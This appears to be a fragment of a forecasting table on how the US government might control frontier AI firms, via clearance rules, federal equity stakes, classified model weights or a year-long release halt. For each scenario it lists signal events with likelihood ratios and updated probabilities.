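| | A company declines a government review, releases its model and suffers no penalty for six months | 0.5 | 11% |
| Clearance rule, 22% | A company's own research team, with no government customer, advertises a job that requires a clearance | 4 | 53% |
| | A company hires more former intelligence officers | 1.05 | 23% |
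| | Companies resume cryptography research with uncleared staff | 0.3 | 8% |
| Federal shares, 25% | A company signs a preliminary agreement | 10 | 77% |
| | A committee of Congress approves a public fund for AI shares | 2 | 40% |
| | OpenAI lists on the stock market without a federal stake | 0.6 | 17% |
| Classified weights, 2% | One house of Congress passes a bill that makes some AI information secret whoever owns it | 8 | 14% |
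| | A contract lets an agency decide who may use a commercial model | 4 | 8% |
| Year-long halt, 3% | The United States mobilizes for a major war | 10 | 24% |
| | One of the three companies says it will keep a finished general model in-house indefinitely | 4 | 11% |
| | All three companies put new general models on sale during 2027 | 0.6 | 2% |
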